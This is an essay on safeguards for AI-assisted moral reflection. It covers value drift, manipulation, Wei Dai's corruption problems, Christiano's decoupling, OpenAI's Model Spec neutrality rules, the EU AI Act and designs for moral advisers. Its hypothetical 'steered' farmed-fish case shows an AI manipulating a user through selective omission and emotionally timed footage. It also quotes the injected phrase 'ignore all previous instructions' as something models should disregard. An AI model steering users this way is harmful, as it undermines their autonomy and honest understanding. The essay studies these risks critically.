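# Safeguards for AI-assisted moral reflection

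## Moral reflection, value drift and manipulation

Moral reflection is thinking, alone or with others, that can change what a person holds to be right or valuable. A man reflects morally when he has always assumed that his sister would look after their mother, talks it over for some weeks and decides that he owes his share. A woman who spends a month considering an argument against eating meat and then keeps eating it has also reflected morally, because her values could have changed even though they did not. People have long done this with friends, clergy and books. They now also do it with AI systems, mainly chatbots, which they can talk to at any hour about subjects such as abortion or a dying parent.

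A chatbot can help people reflect on moral questions, at least by presenting arguments they haven't encountered. It can also move them toward values they would not have chosen. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations with a persuasive chatbot were enough to do this. Safeguards for AI-assisted moral reflection are the rules, tools and institutions that might prevent this harm while preserving the chatbot's help.

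Judging a safeguard requires some way to tell good changes in a person's values from bad ones. This is difficult because a change often looks like a mistake by the person's old values but an improvement by their new ones. One way around this is to ask how the change came about, and leave open whether the new values are correct.

### Endorsed change and value drift

Endorsed change is a change in values that the person would accept on learning how it came about. Suppose a woman who favours long prison sentences teaches evening classes in a prison for a year and comes to oppose such sentences. If she were shown the whole history, including the men she met and the reoffending figures she looked up, she would probably say she had decent reasons for changing her mind.

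Value drift is a change in values that comes from pressure, accident or selection rather than from reasons or experience that the person would endorse. For example, a young lawyer joins a firm where everyone misleads clients in small ways, and five years later it no longer bothers him, though nobody persuaded him that it was acceptable. Selection works on groups. If the staff most troubled by a charity's methods keep resigning, the charity's values drift even though no individual has changed their mind.

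The idea behind endorsed change has a history in the philosophy of autonomy. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions that John Christman set for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Second, this lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the self-reflection is at least minimally rational. The second condition matters because a sufficiently thorough manipulator could instil approval of the manipulation along with the new value. For example, a cult member's endorsement of the cult's methods does not show that the methods were acceptable.

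The standard still has weaknesses. What someone would have accepted can depend on their mood or on who explains it. A person may also be glad of a result but hate the process, like someone who loves speaking French but resents the school that drilled it into them. This person endorses the change if endorsement means keeping the value with full knowledge of the process, but not if it means approving of the process. The first reading seems more useful, since few people would approve of every detail of how their values formed.

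Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that people must at least be able to become aware of a shift in their values, because otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits their deepest commitments. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that the researchers had biased toward one side. Afterwards, the writers' own opinions leaned further toward the assistant's side than those of a control group. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion. Opinions about social media are not deep moral commitments, so the experiment shows how this influence can work more than how dangerous it is.

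According to *Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026), a critic named Aboodi argues that inauthentic value shifts may be a problem when manipulation causes them, but are not an independent problem, and that concern with authenticity is peculiar to Western, educated, rich societies. The cultural objection has some force against the idea of a private "true self" that outside influence can only spoil, but less against the simpler idea that people, or the communities whose guidance they accept, may want to know what has been changing their values.

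The lawyer seems a fair counterexample to the idea that manipulation is the only problem, and there are others involving AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, has a category called "value judgment distortion" for changes to a user's sense of right and wrong that do not reflect the user's authentic values. It includes the case where an AI gives a confident moral verdict and the user adopts it without thinking critically. This can happen without any trickery, so a safeguard designed only to detect manipulators would miss it.

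### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that changes a person's views by means other than good reasons, and it would usually fail if the person fully saw how it worked. For example, a son who wants his mother to sell her house manipulates her if he keeps mentioning burglaries because he knows they frighten her.

Philosophers have not agreed on a tighter definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. Each handles some cases well and others badly. An influential version of the first family holds that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits gaslighting but not nagging or guilt trips, since the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is happening, which is why the definition above includes the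 word "usually". Counting every appeal to feeling as manipulative would also be a mistake. A graphic picture of what smoking does to lungs is not obviously manipulation, even if the smoker learns nothing new from it.

A speaker can also manipulate people with true statements. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who picks the wording for that effect manipulates the patient. The same encyclopedia entry notes that merely selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative. This may be the most important kind of manipulation for AI, because a system that answers questions all day is constantly selecting which information to present.

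The account of manipulation in *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) fits selection well. On this view, influence aimed at a goal is manipulative when the means were not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. A politician who uses sound arguments only because polling suggests they will work therefore counts as manipulative. The account does not require intentions, so it also covers a video site's "watch next" feature, whose function is to keep people watching and whose choice of videos does not depend on whether they give anyone a reason to watch. Klenk concedes that the view needs a clearer account of what revealing reasons involves and may class too much of what generative AI does as manipulative. Formal tests for manipulation are meant to settle such cases but have their own difficulties.

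### The farmed-fish case

Karin eats salmon twice a week and has never thought about the fish. Over several months she talks with an AI about recipes, then health, then where her food comes from. By the end she believes that farmed fish matter morally, and that what happens to salmon in crowded pens gives her a reason to stop buying them.

In the both-sides version of the story, the AI gave her the best evidence for and against the claim that fish feel pain. It set out the argument for extending moral concern to animals and the interests of people who get cheap protein or a steady job from fish farming. It sometimes accepted her objections.

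In the steered version, the AI was trying from the start to lead her to the belief. Everything it showed her was true, but it cited the studies that found signs of pain and left out those that did not. It brought up footage of diseased fish on evenings when she had mentioned feeling low, and it dropped any line of argument that didn't move her.

If Karin saw the full record, including how the AI chose what to show her, she would probably accept the change in the both-sides version. In the steered version, she would probably feel handled and want to look again. The steered change is value drift brought about by manipulation. It counts as manipulation on Klenk's account because the AI's choices of material are explained by their effect on Karin rather than by her need to see the reasons. If she looked again, read the missing studies and still believed the same thing, she would hold the belief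 on grounds she accepts, and the change would become an endorsed one. These conclusions are the same whether or not farmed fish matter morally, and they may well matter.

### Wei Dai's two problems

In 2018 Wei Dai described two problems that apply to Karin's situation and to much larger ones. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, the introduction to an interview with Dai, describes Dai as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency and for long-standing contributions to AI safety.

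One problem is accidental corruption, in which an AI that sincerely tries to help its users leads them into situations where their moral judgment is unreliable. It could give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer them pleasures that part of them cannot resist, like a stronger form of video-game addiction. If users ask for moral arguments, it could produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai acknowledged that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but expected AI to make them much worse by bringing such technology faster than people learn to handle it.

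Dai reached this view by comparing people with machine-learning systems, which learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These systems typically become unreliable on inputs unlike their training examples. Buijsman and colleagues mention image-recognition systems that rely too heavily on colour and texture, and so mistake other bright yellow objects for bananas. Machine-learning systems also typically fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool them. They can be badly wrong on these inputs while reporting high confidence.

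Human moral judgment also formed on a limited range of cases. Dai gives the unfamiliar example of a computer game in which creatures that seem to be sentient have accidentally evolved. Most people have no settled intuition about whether the player may switch it off, or whether it matters if the player saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere. Refusing ever to switch the game off is not a safe default, because running it uses resources that might do more good in other ways.

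The moral counterpart of an adversarial example is an argument or experience that triggers approval without deserving it. An AI can find one without intending to. Suppose it tries to learn what a user most values by proposing options, keeping those the user rates highest and searching for more like them. If the user mistakenly rates some options too highly, the search will favor them just as it favors options the user really prefers, and a more powerful search will find more of these mistakes.

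Dai's comparison drew two objections at the time: that people can reason explicitly, and that explicit reasoning has coped fairly well with environments far from those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replied that both sometimes err in the same direction, and that cults and Nazism show how far other humans have already exploited this weakness.

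The other, deeper objection is that a person's value system seems to be its own standard, so it is unclear what it could be wrong about. A system that labels a lemon "banana", by contrast, is wrong about the lemon. Dai answered that a person's values make sense only within a region of familiar possibilities, and that essentially random verdicts outside it should not count as what the person really values. Dai admitted that this is an intuition, not a worked-out theory. Endorsement offers a partial substitute, since one can ask whether the person would disown the verdict on learning what produced it.

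The other problem Dai raised is deliberate corruption of people's values. When many AI systems work for many owners, each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in a direction that favours the owner. Dai thought that attackers would have the advantage. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error, because it is easy to measure whether the target has started to act as desired. Defence requires telling manipulation apart from useful information and discussion, and nobody has a clear measure of that.

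In a contest to influence values, people who are morally uncertain are also easier to sway than people with simple, fixed values. Someone who is sure that only the glory of their god matters can tell their AI to block every message that might change their mind, and by their own standards they lose nothing. Someone who suspects that they are wrong about important things cannot do this, because they would block messages that might correct them along with those that might corrupt them. If Dai is right, such a contest would over time favour the people who had thought least about whether they were mistaken.

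Dai's later list of neglected problems, *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, still includes both intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that a defence may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades. Solving metaphilosophy roughly means explaining what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it goes right.

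### The two tests

Every safeguard must be tested on both whether it stops value drift and whether it allows endorsed change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an earlier workshop abstract, similarly holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change.

It is easy for a safeguard to prevent value drift or to allow other changes in moral views, but harder to do both. Suppose that an AI assistant screens everything a group of people read, that ten of them would otherwise change their minds on some moral question this year, and that five of those changes would be drift. If the assistant blocks anything liable to alter a moral view, it prevents all ten changes, including the five that aren't drift. All ten happen if it blocks nothing. Safeguards between these extremes need some sign that distinguishes drift from other changes.

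The obvious signs do not work well. A filter that checks conclusions cannot separate the two versions of Karin's story, because she ends with the same belief in both. Checking single messages works little better, since the AI could have shown her any one of those studies in the both-sides version. The two versions differ in what the AI left out over several months, and why. A filter that treats strong emotion as a warning sign would catch the footage of diseased fish, but it would also have caught the diagram of a packed slave ship that British abolitionists circulated in the late eighteenth century, which helped many people see something true. As long as the signs are this poor, a filter strict enough to stop all drift will also stop moral progress.

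The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily people notice them. People who discover that a chatbot has steered them can complain, but those whom a filter has kept from a better moral view generally never find out. Judging safeguards by complaints alone will therefore make strict ones look better than they are.

Those who most fear value drift would restrict moral reflection, or AI's part in it, until people understand these systems better. Others would keep reflection open and have AI raise questions and objections while the individual makes the judgments. A third group prefers group deliberation and structured debate, in which people hear the opposing case from someone who believes it or is assigned to argue it. Advocates of idealization would work out what people would value if they were better informed and thought more clearly, and some would let AI systems act on the answer. Advocates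 of disclosure want an AI's aims to be made public to its users, so that Karin could have known from the first evening what her assistant was trying to do. Others accept that values may go wrong and focus on keeping decisions reversible. The furthest version of this approach is a "long reflection", in which humanity debates its values before doing anything it cannot undo.

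## The case for restricting or postponing moral reflection

Supporters of restriction can admit that moral reflection has often improved people's values and that present values contain mistakes, but they think now is a bad time for such reflection. If AI systems corrupt people's values, the damage may be permanent, whereas people who postpone a good change for ten years can still make it afterwards.

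The people affected may also be unable to see the corruption because, like the cult member, they may approve of whatever changed them. If they then instruct an AI to keep acting on a bad moral view even if they later come to doubt it, the mistake may be impossible to undo.

Some rough guesses suggest that waiting could save far more value than it loses. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to build AI that does what people intend), guessed that humanity would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through failures of deliberation that the wisest people alive could have avoided, and another 10% through failures that are harder to avoid. Dai thought the total was easily more than 50%. Christiano also guessed, in the narrower context of settling space, that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of the value. At that rate, waiting a thousand years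 would lose a millionth of the total. If the wait prevented even a hundredth of the avoidable losses, it would save a thousandth of the total, a thousand times the loss from delay. None of these figures comes from data, but waiting would still be better if Christiano's guess about either the avoidable losses or the delay were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Letting AI compete while people think

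Christiano proposes deferring most moral deliberation until after the singularity, a period in which AI would make technology advance extremely fast. But people would keep competing in the meantime, and competition changes values.

Suppose that one of two rival countries has come to believe that fish can suffer and has passed expensive rules for its salmon farms, while the other has never considered the matter. If they compete for markets and military power, the rules put the first country at a disadvantage, and its citizens feel pressure to drop them. A few decades later, they may no longer believe that fish can suffer, although nobody has shown the belief to be false.

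The two countries could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. Christiano thinks this would be very difficult, because they would have to halt any fighting and any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. In 2021 he proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition instead, so that both continue but the result of one does not depend on the other.

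Each side would first hand the competition to AI systems, which would earn money, provide security and fight if necessary. These systems would gather resources that are useful for almost any goal, so their owners would not need to settle their values first. Humans would soon contribute so little compared with the AI that they would lose almost nothing by withdrawing. Their AI would also shield them from the effects of the competition, including other people's attempts to persuade them. They could then think about fish, and everything else, at their own pace. Once they had a clearer idea of what they wanted, they would tell the AI how to use the resources. If the two sides' AI systems were about equally good, the country that worried about fish would end up with roughly the same share of resources as if it had not worried.

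Christiano imagined people living fairly recognisable lives during this time, talking, refining their norms and raising children. He had in mind at least ten years, perhaps a generation, but later conceded that this might not be realistic. His best guess was that rivals would first reach quick agreements to keep slow thinkers from falling far behind.

The arrangement depends on AI that tries to do what its owner wants. In the steered version of Karin's story, her own assistant manipulates her, so decoupling would not protect her and would put her money under that assistant's control. If her assistant were trustworthy, decoupling could block outside campaigns to change her mind about salmon. She could still change her mind in a way she endorses, but perhaps years later than otherwise.

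Even a trustworthy AI may not know what its owner wants in a strange enough situation. For example, an AI defending one of the two countries might find that the cheapest defence involves creating millions of digital workers that may be conscious. The country's citizens have not decided whether that is acceptable. The rival country will not wait, so they would have to deliberate in a hurry and under competitive pressure, which decoupling was meant to avoid.

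Another difficulty is that the competition may end before people finish reflecting. Two sides that do not yet know which will be stronger have good reason to agree to treat each other with respect, but once one has clearly won, it has much less reason to do so. Christiano suggested that both sides could cut themselves off from news of the competition until they had reached an agreement, but he called this and his other related ideas "pretty weird".

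### Whether reflection would actually stop

Christiano has asked whether shared moral deliberation would pause during the dangerous period, or whether people would keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI not to protect them from what they read there. The second seems much more likely, because people like arguing and many moral questions have deadlines. A parliament has to vote on the assisted-dying bill before it, and a woman whose father is on a ventilator can't put off decisions about his care until the dangerous period ends.

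Dai thought that ordinary argument was already going badly in 2021. Several people close to Dai had become certain that the American presidential election had been stolen, and Dai could not talk them out of it. One of them, whom Dai had once trusted with a lot of money, feared for Dai's life because Dai planned to get a COVID vaccine. Christiano saw little evidence that this kind of backsliding becomes permanent. Dai's anecdotes are few and mostly about factual beliefs, so they support Dai's worry only weakly.

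Postponement without protection delays decisions while people's values continue to drift. A defender of postponement could reply that argument does no lasting harm as long as no AI acts irrevocably on the results, but people would return to the postponed deliberation holding whatever values ten years of argument had left them with. A government could make the protection compulsory, but someone other than the user would then decide which arguments the user may hear.

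Removing competition could also cause drift. Christiano admits that competition serves as a check on people's thinking. A community whose habits of thought lead it to absurd conclusions normally loses ground to others, but under decoupling it would keep its full share of resources and could spend them on projects that nobody really likes. Dai suspected that this check has mattered a great deal, and that good habits of reasoning spread largely because the societies that had them conquered others or outdid them in living standards. Without that pressure, these habits might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to impress others and show loyalty. This is speculative, but if it is even partly true, postponement would have to include some other check on people's thinking.

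### Insulation from untrusted material

Christiano has also suggested a way for people to protect their values without cutting themselves off from everyone else. They could tell their AI to disregard untrusted material when it works out what is good, and rely on carefully chosen material when they want to make moral progress.

Suppose Karin's assistant does her shopping. She tells it to learn her values about food from her conversations with her sister and a few books she picked, and to ignore her video feed. One night a slick video from an unknown account convinces her that fish cannot feel anything, and she remarks that she was silly to worry. The assistant keeps buying what it bought before, and raises the subject again after she has seen her sister.

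Developers already try to protect AI systems from untrusted commands. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives no authority to instructions that a model finds in quoted text or on a web page. If a page tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, the model should disregard that command. Arguments are harder to filter out, because a model has to learn from what it reads. Whether fish feel pain is a factual question, and a model will usually need material from strangers to answer it. The answer is also most of what Karin needs to decide whether salmon matter morally. An assistant that kept untrusted facts from influencing her moral views would exclude much of the relevant evidence, but letting those facts in would also let someone manipulate her with true statements.

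Insulation therefore blocks the slick video, but it also blocks an equally unknown account whose video is right. Its results depend heavily on who chooses the trusted sources. If Karin chooses only people who agree with her, they will rarely correct her, and if her assistant chooses, she gives a possible manipulator more control.

Whole communities could insulate themselves too, which might be hard to reverse. Christiano considered a case where rival groups deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. By then either group might have decided to treat the meeting as a contest, and the other would have no easy way to find out. Small groups whose members trust one another could still think well, but outsiders would have reason to suspect that anything these groups tried to teach them was a trick.

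Christiano's suggested remedies include sharing detailed histories of how each group reached its views and agreeing on limits to manipulation before suspicion grows. A history would help only if the other side could check that nobody had altered it to look better. An early agreement seems more promising, though it requires a definition of manipulation that both sides accept. Dai observed in 2021 that almost nobody was working on how to write or enforce such agreements.

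### AI that takes no side

A more modest restriction leaves people free to reflect and limits what the AI contributes. For moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI's 2025 rules direct the model to present relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". The rules make an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so if a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should clearly say that genocide or slavery is wrong.

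OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want to end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", as it would if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society. This reason is stronger because so many people use chatbots. A chatbot with a mistaken view of euthanasia could nudge hundreds of millions of people towards that view, whereas a priest who held it would mislead one parish. Few of the chatbot's users would have a neighbour who had heard something different.

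OpenAI replaced the 2025 rules on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The approach to contested questions seems to have changed little. 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar".

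A chatbot that followed OpenAI's 2025 rules could not have treated Karin as it did in the steered version. The rules forbid the model to steer users toward an agenda of its own, and they count selective emphasis, concealing relevant facts and psychological manipulation as steering. That covers both the missing studies and the footage on bad evenings. The both-sides version would mostly be allowed, since the model should give the strongest arguments for each position and may argue one side if the user asks. As written, then, the rules prohibit the drift and allow the endorsed change.

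In practice there are gaps. Karin might be using a cooking app that a seafood company has built on OpenAI's model. OpenAI generally lets such developers set the model's viewpoint. It gives the example of a developer who tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and notes that the user may not know this. Its usage policies prohibit some forms of deliberate deception. It also promises to be stricter in ChatGPT, where it says it will never use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity.

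OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. It has published a set of tests that check as many of the rules as possible with a small number of representative examples. Such tests could show whether a model takes a stance on euthanasia when asked, but they would probably miss a pattern of omissions spread over several months of dinner conversations. Whether salmon matter morally is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the new version have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

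### Whether reticence is neutral

In its 2025 rules, OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda that "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", and it tells the model not to avoid subjects merely because they are controversial.

A model can also favour existing opinion in less obvious ways. OpenAI asks its models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but a new moral view starts with little acceptance, however good the arguments for it. Under the same rule, a chatbot in 1750 would have given most of its attention to defences of slavery. The rule has an exception for human rights, but in 1750 the list of clear wrongs would have reflected the opinions of the time and left slavery out. Because the present exception covers human rights, a question about farmed fish is treated as a question about slavery would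 have been then.

The model also influences people by what it leaves unmentioned. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model, when asked for a tobacco company's business plan, stresses the need to justify the company ethically. By the same reasoning, if Karin asks for a salmon recipe, the model should just give her one. If she later asks whether farmed salmon is a good choice, it can mention the crowded pens. OpenAI's example about getting a dog shows the intended tone. The approved answer mentions that adoption can save a life and then gives the advantages of a breeder, while the rejected one presents adoption as the better choice. With this approach, people who never think to ask about the moral reasons may not hear them.

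The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) tries to define neutrality without measuring how popular each view is. It proposes choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, and acknowledges that the result will not always be ideal. This would prevent a large group's view from outweighing a small group's, provided that somebody has recognised the small group as a side. The method could still fail to protect animals such as fish, which cannot approve or disapprove of an answer, and people such as slaves in 1750, whom those choosing the sides might well have left out.

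The best defence of reticence is that taking moral stances would probably have been worse. In 1750, a chatbot that took stances would most likely have adopted the majority's and argued patiently and skilfully for slavery. A reticent one would at least have given the best arguments for abolition to anyone who asked. This comparison seems right to me, but it does not justify giving views attention in proportion to how widely they are accepted. OpenAI could drop that part of the rule and still keep its models from taking sides.

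### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have restricted methods of influence rather than opinions. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

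Karin's steered assistant might well meet the conditions about technique and informed decision, but the case would probably fail on harm, because she only stopped buying salmon. A separate clause bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, and it too requires significant harm. Feeling low on some evenings would probably not count as such a vulnerability. The ban also concerns behaviour, so it would not cover an AI that changed Karin's view of fish without affecting anything she did.

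Lawmakers had reason to add the harm condition, because without it courts would have to judge many advertisements and fundraising appeals by a concept that philosophers have not been able to define. With the condition, the law blocks hardly any endorsed change, but it also permits most value drift.

### The cost of waiting

The estimate that each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value assumes that the harm of waiting should be measured against everything that might happen over an enormous future. By that measure, almost any present wrong looks negligible. By common estimates, fish farms kill about a hundred billion fish a year. If these fish matter morally, about a trillion deaths, many of them painful, could occur during a ten-year postponement of the question. Similarly, a proposal in 1780 to put off the debate about slavery until calmer times would have made enslaved people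 bear the harm of everyone else's caution.

Supporters of postponement can answer that people need not settle a moral question before taking cheap precautions. A country unsure about fish could require farms to stun them before slaughter and repeal the rule later if it proved pointless. This is a good answer, but it requires relaxing the restriction somewhat, since people have to think about fish enough to decide that a precaution is worthwhile.

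The case for restriction looks strongest for commitments that people cannot take back. Christiano attributed most of the avoidable 10% loss to people's ability to lock in a poor view, and was most inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Such a limit would have left Karin free to change her mind again, though it would not have stopped her assistant from steering her.

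## AI as a partner in one person's moral thinking

Some people who worry about corrupted values would restrict the AI's role in moral reflection, not the reflection itself. They think a person can work through a moral question with an AI if the AI asks questions, supplies facts and raises objections but leaves the conclusion to the person. This role requires more than neutrality. A neutral chatbot sets out the arguments about euthanasia on request, while a partner in reflection might also ask a man who opposes euthanasia why he thinks his father's doctors were right to switch off the ventilator.

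*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) starts from ordinary moral failings, such as giving to a charity without knowing how it uses the money, choosing a local cause because it is moving although the money would do more elsewhere, or meaning to look into charities and never doing so. An AI could find a charity's accounts and point out the pattern in a donor's past gifts. It could also just name the best charity, but Landes and colleagues think even a correct answer would not make the donor a better moral agent.

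Their argument rests on the difference between taking someone's word and seeing for oneself. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, her belief is only as reliable as he is. If he points out of the window, she sees the rain and no longer has to trust him. The person pointing something out doesn't have to be sincere. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her new paper, and when she thinks it over she finds a real mistake. Likewise, they argue, an AI that believes nothing it says could still lead someone to a moral truth.

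If they are right, people could reflect safely with AI systems they don't trust, which would be very useful while nobody knows how far to trust these systems. But Sonja can see the weather through a window whether or not Rahij is honest. In the steered version of Karin's story, Karin also saw for herself, but the AI chose what she saw. Thinking a question through for oneself protects well against false claims and bad arguments, but much less well against an AI that chooses what one considers.

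### An adviser that applies the user's values

*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI adviser based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, the adviser would take the user's own principles into account, so a hunter and a vegetarian might get different answers to the same question. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such an adviser would strengthen people's moral autonomy and help them bring their general principles into line with their judgments about particular cases.

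This adviser does give verdicts, but it bases them on the user's own values. It suits people who know what they value and lack time or information. For example, a woman who wants her pension to avoid arms companies needs an AI to read the fund documents, not to question her about the ethics of war. It suits other people less well. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values change frequently, and that people often do not hold or recognise them explicitly.

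### A Socratic assistant

In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara argues that earlier designs leave users too little autonomy. Lara's alternative builds on a 2020 proposal by Lara and Jan Deckers for an assistant that keeps questioning the user, as Socrates did. It is meant to make users better at forming and testing moral beliefs. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers's assistant would supply evidence, clarify concepts, check arguments, make users aware of their limitations and advise them on how to carry out their decisions. If a user said that fish can't suffer because they don't scream, it might ask whether a person who has lost their voice can suffer.

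Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to judge whether a user's conclusions are ethically plausible. Without this function, the assistant would help a man reason carefully from the premise that only his own family matters. But to make that judgment, the assistant needs some view of what is plausible, and its questions will probably reflect that view. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, doubts that a Socratic machine could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. An AI could therefore steer its users without giving a verdict, for example by asking, "Have you seen what sea lice do to a salmon?"

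### The co-reasoning adviser

Lang's own proposal is a "co-reasoning" adviser that would know far more about its user. It would build one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, drawing on interviews, questionnaires and perhaps records of the user's purchases and searches. Its advice would aim to bring the two models closer together. It would also point out when the user's stated values, hopes and behaviour didn't fit together, and ask why.

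People's hopes change, which creates a dilemma that Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user began with, so it resists both drift and changes that the user would endorse. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever the user says today, so it follows both. In Lang's example, an adviser reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals, and she denies that they are hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the ideals and be disowning them because meat is hard to give up.

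Lang would have the adviser ask the user whether an apparent change in their values is real. The adviser would expect more explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small one with an obvious cause. The user would have to show only that they now hold the new value, not that it is correct. If the conversation didn't settle the question, the adviser would leave its picture of the user unchanged and wait for more evidence.

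### Karin's dinner under two designs

Suppose Karin gave up farmed salmon in March, after the both-sides conversations. In December she has twelve people coming to dinner, and salmon is on special offer. She tells her adviser that she no longer thinks fish matter, and asks whether she should buy the salmon.

The kind of adviser Giubilini and Savulescu describe could start from a principle Karin gave it in the spring, that nobody should pay for an animal's suffering just to save money. It would check the evidence on fish pain and the price of the alternatives, then advise against the salmon. It could also start from what she has just said and tell her to go ahead. Either answer would follow from something she has stated, and she would have it in seconds. But telling the adviser to apply her values doesn't settle which statement it should use, and neither answer helps her understand why she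 made both.

The co-reasoning adviser reminds her of what she said in March and asks whether she ever believed it. She says she did. It asks what has changed, and she replies that fish lack a cortex, the part of the brain that some scientists think conscious pain requires. The adviser gives her the main counterargument, that other parts of a fish's brain may do the same job, and says scientists still disagree. It asks when she came across the argument about the cortex. She admits she went looking for it after she saw the price, and that she had felt guilty at the fish counter. The adviser mentions that she cooked for ten people in June without buying fish, and asks what makes December different.

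Karin might decide that she still cares about fish and is mainly worried about money, and make a bean stew. Or she might decide that the argument about the cortex is good, however she came to find it, and buy the salmon. The adviser would then revise its picture of her.

The longer conversation does better on both tests because it makes it harder for Karin's values to slide unnoticed but still lets her change her mind. But it depends on reading her guilt correctly. Lang would count a person's feeling that they have betrayed their integrity as evidence, though not proof, that they still hold the old value. Lang's exception is Huckleberry Finn, who feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believes that helping him is wrong. An adviser that trusted Huck's guilt would have pushed him to turn Jim in.

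The adviser would also tend to defend the values a user already held when they started using it, because Lang wants it to support by default those the user has endorsed on reflection. Suppose Karin had got her view of fish from the steered conversations and then bought a co-reasoning adviser. If she later began to abandon that view, the adviser would ask her why, but it might never ask how she had come to hold it. Developers could have it ask about the history of old values as well as new ones, though people would probably tire of an adviser that did this often.

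Such an adviser would also know enough about Karin to manipulate her skilfully. Lang accepts that users may defer to a machine that seems to know them better than they know themselves, and may even come to match its false description of them. Lang suggests limiting the adviser by default to text and to facts worded as neutrally as possible, and points out that advertisers, politicians and friends influence people all the time. But advertisers rarely know a person's hopes and lapses this well, and the adviser, unlike a friend, would probably be a company's product.

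Some users will hope to become worse people. Lang's example is an aspiring eugenicist who approves of forced sterilisation. Developers could have the adviser refuse to support values that fall far outside present moral debate, but in some places in 1750 that rule would have excluded abolition. Lang prefers to reply that close questioning should weaken bad values. This is plausible for values that rest on factual mistakes or on never having met the people affected, but less so for cruelty that is consistent and well informed.

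### Finding considerations without justifying conclusions

Rivelli (2025) argues in *AIMED* that AI may help people discover options and considerations, but that nothing it produces counts as a justification. The distinction comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, who separated the way a scientist arrives at a hypothesis from the evidence that supports it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but the dream is not evidence for it. On Rivelli's view, an AI can display an argument but only a person can assert it, because asserting it means taking responsibility for it.

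Rivelli wrote the rule for committees of experts. One group chooses a guiding moral principle and has an AI draft several competing proposals, each as a step-by-step procedure. Another group then debates the proposals without the AI and records its own reasons for the one it picks. Rivelli takes seriously the objection that people over-trust machines and the committee would simply approve what the AI wrote. Rivelli replies that the committee has to compare several proposals, that flaws are easier to find in a procedure than in persuasive prose, and that members can't give the AI's recommendation as their reason. These precautions are sensible, but Rivelli offers no experiment showing they are enough.

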